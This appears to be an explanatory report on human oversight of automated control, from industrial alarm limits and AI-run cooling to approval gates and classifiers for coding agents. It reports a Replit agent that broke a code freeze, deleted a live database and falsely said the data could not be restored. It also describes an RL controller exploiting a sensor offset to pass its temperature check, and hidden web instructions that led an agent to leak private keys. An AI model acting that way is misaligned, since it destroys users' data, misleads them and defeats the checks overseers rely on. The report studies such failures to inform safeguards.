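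Britain's regulator then commissioned research into alarm systems, and in 1999 an industry association, EEMUA, published benchmarks in its Publication 191. Under these benchmarks, an average of one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation is very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute very likely to be unacceptable. In the first ten minutes after an upset, an operator should be able to manage up to ten alarms, while more than 100 is definitely excessive. The Milford Haven alarms arrived at a rate of 250 in ten minutes. The benchmarks are based on industrial experience, so a plant that meets them still has to test whether its own operators can cope.

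Any model that sends warnings to the control room uses part of the same allowance. Suppose a model checks 500 machines every hour and raises a false alarm in only 0.5 per cent of its checks. It would produce 60 false alarms a day. The operator's allowance of one alarm every ten minutes is 144 a day, so these false alarms alone would use more than 40 per cent of it.

### Google's cooling: from advice to direct control

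Google's data centres show that a model that only advises can take up operators' time. Servers turn almost all their electricity into heat, and the cooling plant that removes it has many pumps, fans and chillers (large refrigeration machines) whose best settings depend on each other and on the weather. In 2016 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced that a machine-learning system had cut the energy bill for cooling by 40 per cent. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reports that the system recommended settings and data centre managers decided whether to use them.

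The operators learned from the recommendations, for example that spreading the cooling over more machines saved energy. But Gamble and Gao (2018) report in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. The later system chooses new settings every five minutes, or 288 times a day. An operator who spent one minute on each choice would need almost five hours a day, and a recommendation would be out of date by the time a busy operator reached it.

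Google therefore let the system act by itself. Every five minutes, it collects readings from thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use and temperature. The system discards settings whose effects it cannot predict with enough confidence, and checks the rest against safety limits the operators have defined. It sends the best remaining settings from the cloud to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them. If the AI breaks a safety limit, control switches automatically to a neutral state. Operators can also leave AI mode at any time and return the cooling to conventional rules.

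The operators thus went from approving each action to setting limits and supervising. The system can drop uncertain settings instead of referring them to the operators, because another acceptable setting is usually available.

Gamble and Gao report that direct control improved cooling efficiency by 12 per cent at launch and by around 30 per cent after nine months. These figures refer to the energy needed for each unit of cooling, compared with performance before AI control, whereas the earlier 40 per cent saving refers to the cost of cooling. The two sets of figures therefore do not show that removing the operators' approval reduced the savings. If operators were already following recommendations during part of the period before AI control, the 30 per cent came on top of what they had saved.

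Google gave up some savings for safety by restricting the system to a narrower operating range than the equipment allowed. It planned to widen the range as the technology matured. Part of the rise from 12 to 30 per cent may have come from changes in the equipment or in how staff ran it rather than from learning, since a comparison with past performance cannot rule these out.

### A fairer comparison in two buildings

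DeepMind and Google later worked with Trane, a company that provides building controls, to run a similar system at two sites outside Google. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes these experiments, which used a better comparison. In reinforcement learning, a system learns from the results of its own actions which ones lead to the best outcome, here the lowest energy use. For three months at each site, this system and Trane's rule-based controller ran the cooling on alternate days. The researchers left out the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand.

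The system used about 9 per cent less energy than the rules at a university and 13 per cent less at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. These savings are smaller than Google's, but the evidence for them is stronger. Engineers had tuned the rules beforehand, which made them harder to beat, and Luo and colleagues expect larger savings over an average plant. However, both tests took place between the warm and cool seasons, and the system saved less when the weather was hot and demand was high, so the saving over a whole year could be smaller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the work as two field experiments, not as a broad, lasting rollout.

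To check that a proposed setting is safe, the system uses ten neural networks to predict the temperature it would lead to, then adds the standard deviation of their predictions, a measure of how much they disagree, to the average. Suppose the cooling water must not exceed 45 degrees Fahrenheit. If the average is 44 degrees and the standard deviation is 0.5, the total is 44.5 and the setting passes. With the same average but a standard deviation of 1.5, the total is 45.5 and the system rejects the setting. The system chooses from up to 100,000 candidates in this way. If none passes, it hands control back to the rules.

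Turning the system on required more human involvement than turning it off. An operator had to flip a switch before the building would accept any settings from the AI. Control returned to the rules automatically if the AI broke a limit by too much or produced no settings. People on either side could also switch the AI off if they were uncomfortable with its choices. After a manual shutdown, someone at Trane had to turn it on again. A false alarm loses some energy savings, but a person gets to look at the problem before the AI resumes.

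The people setting the limits found this task harder than supervising. Building managers could judge whether a situation was acceptable, but they had never had to list every unacceptable situation in advance. They and the engineers eventually wrote 59 limits on the system's actions and 24 on their effects, such as water temperatures. Some limits contradicted each other and left the system with no permitted settings. Others were so tight that the settings produced by the ordinary rules broke them too. The engineers found many of these mistakes by comparing the AI's settings with those produced by the rules, and then worked with Trane to relax the limits.

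Sensors also disagreed in this project. The building used one main sensor to check that the cooling water stayed within its limit of 45 degrees, but each chiller had its own sensor too. One chiller's sensor read 2 degrees higher than the main one, so the AI learned to set that chiller to 47 degrees, which made the main sensor read 45. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, which is right if the main sensor was correct. If it was reading 2 degrees too low, the water would have been too warm, and every check based on that sensor would still have passed. Such an error might make some people in an office building uncomfortable, but a plant that relies on temperature to keep a reaction under control would need an independent interlock.

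### A model that sets the valves

Both cooling systems had a conventional controller to fall back on, but Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR tested AI at a plant in Japan on a job that conventional control had never managed. The plant has a distillation column, a tall vessel that separates liquids by their boiling points. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* explains that the column extracts butadiene from substances with very similar boiling points, and that the controllers could not adjust two key valves well enough when the weather changed. So experienced operators set the valves by hand, day and night.

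Engineers trained a reinforcement learning system on a simulation of the plant. Before connecting it to the valves, they checked how it would have behaved on past and live data, including whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. The plant kept its existing interlocks, and staff prepared a response in case the AI malfunctioned. People approved the system's general behaviour before it started, rather than each adjustment.

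The AI controlled the valves for 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. According to the companies, the products met their standards, and operators only had to monitor the system. The test continued after a maintenance shutdown, and the owner, by then called ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the system in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that the system cut steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40 per cent compared with manual control. That figure covers the steam used to keep the column's liquid at the right level, not the whole plant's energy use.

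All these results come from the companies that make and use the system. They compared it with earlier manual operation rather than alternating the two daily, as Luo and colleagues did. In their announcements, the companies do not report how often an operator corrected the AI or an interlock stopped it. "Basically, no human intervention was required" could still mean a few corrections, and those would be the most useful evidence about the human check. Even a perfect 35-day record would reveal little about accidents expected at a plant once in thousands of years, so the interlocks remain necessary.

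Yokogawa has since used its AI agents at a larger site, the Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In November 2025, it and the oil company Aramco announced that several of the agents were controlling the removal of acidic gases there. They reported that the plant used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and solvent and that operators had less manual work. These too are the companies' own figures.

The chemical plant's fallback depends on human skill, whereas Google's system falls back on conventional rules. If the AI fails at the distillation column, people have to set the valves by hand again, which took years of experience to learn. ENEOS Materials says that its experienced staff are retiring, which is one reason it wanted the AI. The longer the AI does the job well, the less chance their replacements will have to learn it, as Bainbridge warned. Regular practice at the real column, one of her remedies,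 would reduce the steam savings, but operators could also train on the simulator used to produce the AI.

### What the security agencies recommend

On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, which gives voluntary advice on using AI in the computer systems that monitor and control physical equipment. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work and announced it with the US signals intelligence agency (NSA, 2025).

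The agencies advise companies to "limit active control" by AI without a human in the loop, because of safety concerns and delays. If a model only makes recommendations, they suggest putting those recommendations through the company's existing procedure for approving changes. They are more cautious about a model that controls equipment directly, since a problem can grow before operators notice it. For such a model, they suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes in the plant's state to trigger human intervention.

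The agencies' guidance is closer to escalation than to approval of every output. Strict approval would have stopped Google's system from changing its settings every five minutes, and the word "limit" does not rule such systems out. But the agencies do not say how much direct control is acceptable or how long an operator should have to respond. Layer-of-protection analysis could provide those numbers. A company could allow direct control only where interlocks and physical protection keep the risk acceptable even if the operator does nothing, and treat the operator as an additional safeguard.

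The agencies write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", because AI may not be reliable enough for critical decisions and can invent plausible but false information, which might lead operators into unsafe conditions. They see language models being used mainly in business systems, and other kinds of machine learning closer to the equipment. A language model might summarise a maintenance log, for example, but it should not decide whether the interlock on the solvent tank may be switched off for repairs. An operator's approval would be weak protection there, because a convincing false explanation is harder to reject than an implausible number.

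The agencies also want every AI-controlled process to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Companies should decide in advance how poorly the AI must perform before the process switches back, and plan how staff can bypass or replace the system. Because people lose manual skills when they rely on AI, CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend training them to check its output against other evidence, including vibration, temperature and voltage readings and their own senses. At the solvent tank, someone could go and read the gauge before trusting the level on the screen.

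Cloud-based control is hard to reconcile with one of the security recommendations. The agencies prefer designs that send data out of the plant without giving the AI permanent access to the plant, so that an attacker who takes over the AI cannot reach the equipment. This works when the AI only gives advice, because a person can enter the recommended setting, but a cloud system that changes settings every five minutes needs access to the plant. Google's local check against separate limits reduces the damage an intruder could do, but it cannot stop them from choosing harmful settings within those limits. Running the model inside the plant avoids the cloud connection but makes the company responsible for maintaining and protecting the model.

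## When should a software agent stop and ask for approval?

Unlike an operator at a chemical plant, who has interlocks and relief valves as a backup, a software agent has only the protections its developer or user has set up. Sometimes the only one is a message asking for permission. An agent that asks too rarely may destroy something nobody can restore, but people approve requests without reading them when there are too many.

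A language model only produces text, so it cannot delete a file by itself. Its developer gives it a list of tools, such as reading a file, running a command or sending an email. To use one, the model writes a tool call, which contains the tool's name and the necessary details in a fixed format. An ordinary program carries out the call and adds the result to the model's input, and the model then writes the next call. Because the program carries out every call, it can also act as an approval gate by holding a call until a person approves or rejects it.

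### Before, after or on a trigger

Until August 2026, the coding agent Claude Code normally asked its user for approval before running a command or changing a file, as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains.

Other agents run the whole task and leave the person to review the result. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, tried nine agent systems and found that they rarely asked for confirmation during a task. Those that paused did so because they could not continue without something, such as a password.

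An agent can also work alone until it reaches a set trigger, such as a payment, which is a form of escalation.

### The Replit deletion

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing without his permission. The agent still ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. When Lemkin asked about restoring the data, the agent told him it was impossible, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

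The freeze was only a sentence in the conversation, which the program that carried out the tool calls did not enforce, and the agent had enough access to wipe the database. Reviewing the agent's work afterwards would have been too late if the data could not be restored. Lemkin's experience also shows that a user should not rely on the agent to judge whether an action is reversible. If he had believed its reply, he might have given up on data he could restore.

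Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company announced that it would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and pointed out that users could restore a whole project from a backup with one click. It also promised a mode that would let the agent discuss plans without changing the code. These measures limit the damage an agent can do or make it repairable, but none of them adds a permission prompt.

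### Why people approve almost everything

Claude Code users approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic data cited in March by the blog gu-log (2026), which called the review "theater". In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97 per cent and described it as a sign that review can become a habit.

The approval rate alone cannot show whether users read the prompts. Anthropic notes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which a careful reviewer would also approve. Suppose five of every 1,000 commands are dangerous. A user who catches all five and allows the rest approves 99.5 per cent, while one who never reads a prompt approves 100 per cent. Real users reject about 30 in 1,000, and many of those rejections may come from people who simply want the work done differently.

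Planting dangerous commands is a better test. Anthropic slipped one into the coding session of each of 1,053 testers, disguised as a routine request, and only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) stopped it, according to Hyrax. The detection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Some of that decline may be because people who click quickly get through more prompts, and so make up more of those tested late in a session.

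Even at the early figure, five out of six people missed the command, so asking fewer questions would not be enough. The testers were paid and may have cared less about the damage than people working on their own projects. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing these prompts with an automated check. But so few testers caught the command that an employer should not rely on permission prompts without running a similar test.

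Users seem to pay more attention to plans. They reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, which Hyrax takes as evidence that developers read plans carefully and approve individual prompts by reflex. That is plausible, but plans also give people more to disagree with. Someone may reject a sound plan because they prefer another approach, while few people care how an agent lists the files in a folder.

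Experienced users rely less on approving each step. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for new users. They had moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop control, which can be sensible if they know which moments need attention and are watching at those moments.

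### How often to check a long task

Zhou and colleagues studied how often an agent should ask when its actions can be redone. They first watched eight people use three commercial agents for tasks such as booking a hotel and turning invoices into a spreadsheet. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one of them said they would rather do the task themselves than check every step.

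Most people dealt with errors the same way. They compared the final result with what they wanted (confirm), went through the agent's steps from the beginning to find the first mistake (diagnose), told the agent how to fix it (correct), and waited while it repeated the work from there (redo). The agent's list of actions did not always show the mistake. In one case the list showed a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July.

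Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses when to check. It assumes that once a step goes wrong, every later step is wrong too. If a person has confirmed everything up to step i and the next check comes after step j, the expected remaining time is

T(i, j) = check + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at step m) × [diagnose steps i+1 to m + correct + redo steps m to j + V(m − 1)]

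The sum covers every step between i and j where the first error could occur. V(j) is the shortest expected time from step j to the end, assuming the later checks are also well placed. A program works backwards from the last step and finds the best next check for each starting point, which gives a complete schedule.

Suppose an agent carries out eight steps, each of which takes 20 seconds and has a 90 per cent chance of being right. A check takes the user 10 seconds, and looking for an error takes 3 seconds per step. The table shows the extra time, excluding the first run and the time needed to type any corrections.

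| When the user checks | No error | One error, at step 2 | One error, at step 7 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 80 s | 113 s | 113 s | 109 s |
| After steps 4 and 8 | 20 s | 96 s | 79 s | 79 s |
| After step 8 only | 10 s | 166 s | 81 s | 108 s |

If the only check is at the end and step 2 has an error, the check takes 10 seconds, finding the error takes 6, redoing seven steps takes 140 and checking again takes 10. A check halfway through avoids redoing steps 5 to 8. Averaged over all possible errors, including new ones in the repeated steps, checking every step takes as long as checking only at the end, and adding one check in the middle saves about half a minute.

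The best schedule depends on the agent's accuracy. If the agent got each step right 99 per cent of the time, checking every step would average 83 seconds, checking twice 25 and checking only at the end 19. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated 16-step task. When accuracy was 70 per cent or less, the model placed a check after almost every step, and at 99 per cent it placed only one, at the end. If a few steps are much less reliable than the rest, the checks cluster around them.

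### The test with 48 people

To test the model, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks scheduled by the model and once with a single check at the end. Both versions contained an error at the same point. The model's schedule cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants (81 per cent) preferred it.

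Almost all of the benefit came from early errors. The extra checks reduced the time taken by about 29 per cent for errors near the start and about 2 per cent for errors in the middle, but increased it by 4.5 per cent for late errors. Each check was also 38 per cent quicker, because people only had to think about the most recent steps.

The saving would probably be smaller in everyday use. Every task in this comparison contained an error, but at the accuracy Zhou and colleagues assumed for the agent, about a third of tasks would have none, and extra checks on those would only add time. Zhou and colleagues also didn't test a check after every step with human participants. They ruled it out using a simulation, in which too many checks and too few both made the task slower.

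A more serious limitation is that the model assumes people notice every error when they check. In the first study, participants missed an error in five of 40 trials, and Anthropic's testers missed far more. When people miss errors, a task can pass every check and still be wrong, and the model does not account for this.

The model also measures only time. If an agent emails the wrong person at step 3, redoing the step won't undo the mistake, so a check after step 4 is too late, even if it fits the schedule. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems could require a check before high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is.

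### Asking before actions that cannot be undone

Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, has an "action guard" that sorts actions by whether someone can undo them (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, *Magentic-UI*, 2025). Developers label each type of action in advance. The agent asks before uploading a file, which is always irreversible, but scrolls without asking because scrolling never is. Some clicks can be undone and others can't, since one button might open a menu and another might pay for a flight, so a language model decides whether each click needs approval.

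Twelve people tried the system on tasks such as ordering a pizza. Six saw no need to approve adding an item to the cart, which is easy to undo, but participants wanted to approve payments. Four asked for a third option besides approving and rejecting, which suggests that yes or no is often not enough when the agent is nearly right.

Mozannar and colleagues also tested the system on 24 scenarios, including fraudulent pop-ups and web pages with hidden instructions for the agent. None of the attacks succeeded with the normal settings. When the researchers switched the protections off, hidden instructions led the agent to leak private keys, among other things. Besides the action guard, the protections included isolated software containers and a separate browser without the user's passwords, so the test does not show how much the guard contributed. It also does not show how often the guard interrupts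 ordinary work unnecessarily.

The agent can also ask for help when it is stuck. In another experiment, Mozannar and colleagues used a language model to play a user who had extra information about each task. The share of tasks completed rose from 30.3 to 51.9 per cent, although the agent asked for help in only 10 per cent of tasks. But the simulated user also supplied the final answer in 18 per cent of tasks, so part of the gain came from those answers.

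### Execute, ask or refuse

A guard that can only label actions safe or unsafe is poorly suited to an action that is harmless in itself but may not be what the user wants. In *SAFETY SENTRY*, Chen, Hu and Wang (2026) therefore trained a small language model to choose between three responses. It executes a clear and limited action, such as creating one support ticket. It asks the user when something important is missing or unclear, for example when two files have the same name. It refuses actions such as leaking data or destroying audit records, whatever the user wants.

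The model gives each response a probability. If refusal is the most likely, the action stops there. Otherwise the guard calculates

q = P(execute) / (P(execute) + P(ask))

and executes the action only if q reaches a threshold, set at 0.68 in the main test. With probabilities of 60 per cent for executing, 30 for asking and 10 for refusing, q is 0.67, so the guard asks. An organisation can raise the threshold to get more questions without retraining the model. The best balance between the two kinds of error was at 0.78 for a password manager and 0.38 for a ticketing system.

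Chen and colleagues tested the guard on 1,436 proposed actions, about half of them from agents working on real business software filled with invented data. They also tested it on an email service they had left out of the training.

| Result | Main test | Unfamiliar email service |
|---|---|---|
| Asked although the action could go ahead | 5% | 16% |
| Went ahead although it should have asked | 5% | 8% |
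| Refused when it should have | 93% | 94% |

Chen and colleagues picked the threshold of 0.68 using the test data, which can make results look better than they are, but a threshold chosen on separate data gave almost the same error rates. The results varied more when the researchers changed the agent whose actions the guard reviewed, with the share of actions that went ahead without a necessary question ranging from 5.5 to 14.7 per cent.

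Safety Sentry gave the right response in 91 per cent of cases, compared with 73 per cent for Claude Opus 4.7, the best general-purpose model tested. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because "right" meant following a rubric that Chen and colleagues had written and used to train it. Two language models applied the rubric, and the researchers settled disagreements between them and audited the test set.

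A third of the test actions called for a question, probably a far larger share than in ordinary work. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 950 are fine, 40 need a question and ten need a refusal. At the main test's error rates, the guard would ask roughly 48 needless questions and at most 38 necessary ones. On an unfamiliar service, it would ask roughly 157 needless ones. That is still much better than asking about all 1,000 actions, but the right answer to most of the questions would be "yes", and people could again get used to approving them.

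### Seven levels of human involvement

*AutoResearchClaw* (Liu, Qiu et al., 2026) compares seven levels of human involvement in a single system. The system's agents take a research idea through 23 stages, from searching the literature to running experiments and writing a paper. The researchers ran the system on ten topics at each level. Papers were scored from 1 to 10 and accepted at 5 or above.

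| Mode | When a person steps in | Valid papers | Average score | Accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Auto | Never | 8 | 4.03 | 2 |
| Gate-Only | At three fixed checkpoints | 10 | 5.03 | 5 |
| Pre-Experiment | At three points before the experiment | 8 | 4.28 | 3 |
| Post-Experiment | At three points after it | 6 | 5.08 | 3 |
| CoPilot | At six important decisions | 8 | 7.27 | 7 |
| Thorough | Between all phases | 7 | 4.86 | 3 |
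| Step-by-Step | At every stage | 10 | 5.19 | 5 |

CoPilot did best, and with fewer interventions than Step-by-Step (Liu and colleagues report 6 and 23 in one place, and 19 and 29 in another). People in CoPilot mode also gave guidance, in addition to approving or rejecting work. On one topic, the fully automatic system compared eight ways of testing a model and got the same result for all of them. The results were real measurements, so they passed the automatic check for invented data, but they were useless for comparing the methods. In CoPilot mode, a person told the system to check whether the methods gave different results, and the new experiment produced usable data.

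The advantage over Step-by-Step is harder to explain. Liu and colleagues gave each mode the same input at the stages it covered, so Step-by-Step should have had the same guidance plus some extra approvals. They suggest that those approvals added noise. Chance may also have contributed, because the results vary a lot from run to run. When they ran the fully automatic system three times per topic and kept the best paper, its average score rose from 4.03 to 5.62. That gain is larger than the difference between most of the modes, though smaller than CoPilot's lead. With only ten topics, the experiment supports asking for substantial input at a few important decisions, but it can't show that six is the right number.

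### Ways to ask less often

A sandbox is an isolated environment where an agent can work without access to the rest of the computer or the internet. The agent needs no approval inside it, because nothing it breaks there matters much. Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84 per cent in its own use. But somebody has to configure the sandbox for each new capability, and tasks such as sending an email or updating a live website require access outside it.

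Narrow permissions limit what the agent can access rather than the environment it runs in. An agent that only writes sales reports can use a read-only database login. But somebody must work out in advance what access the task requires. If the permissions are too narrow, the agent gets stuck, and a user in a hurry may give it full access.

Backups make it possible to repair some mistakes, such as deleted files and bad code, provided the agent can't delete the backups too. They can't recall an email or make leaked data secret again. Restoring an old copy also loses any work done since the backup was made, which could be a whole day's orders for a database backed up every night.

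Unlike these three measures, an automated classifier has to recognise dangerous actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. If it keeps blocking something the agent tries to do, the user eventually gets a prompt, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic made auto mode the default for most plans in August 2026, but customers on the Enterprise plan still have to switch it on.

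How many dangerous actions the classifier misses depends heavily on the test:

| Who or what checked | Actions tested | Missed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Dangerous commands planted among routine prompts | 86% |
| Auto mode's classifier | The same planted commands | 11% |
| Auto mode's classifier, earlier test | Real cases where the agent had gone too far | 17% |
| Auto mode's classifier, independent test | 128 ambiguous situations | 81% |

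The 17 per cent figure comes from Anthropic's own benchmarks, as reported in Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, along with a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent on real traffic. The 81 per cent figure comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The independent test deliberately used unclear cases, so its result is not an estimate for everyday use, but it shows that the classifier is weakest when the user's authorisation is unclear. Anthropic also names ambiguous intent as a reason risky actions may get through. The user often knows the answer in those cases, so asking is worth the interruption.

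A classifier can also make human review easier by reducing the number of cases. Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, ten of them dangerous. With a miss rate of 17 per cent and a false-block rate of 0.4 per cent, the classifier stops about eight dangerous commands and 40 harmless ones. One in six of the commands a person then reviews is dangerous, instead of one in 1,000, which helps because people miss errors most easily when they are rare. The other two dangerous commands would run without review.

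Whether two misses are acceptable depends on what the commands can affect. In a sandbox with a backup, they might set someone back an hour, but on a live system they could destroy a company's records. Resilient Cyber reports Anthropic's warning that auto mode cannot simply replace a careful reviewer on critical systems. But Anthropic's test suggests that people rarely review permission prompts carefully. It would be safer to give the agent no permission at all for an action as serious as deleting a live database. A person would then have to log in and delete the database themselves, which takes more thought than clicking "approve".
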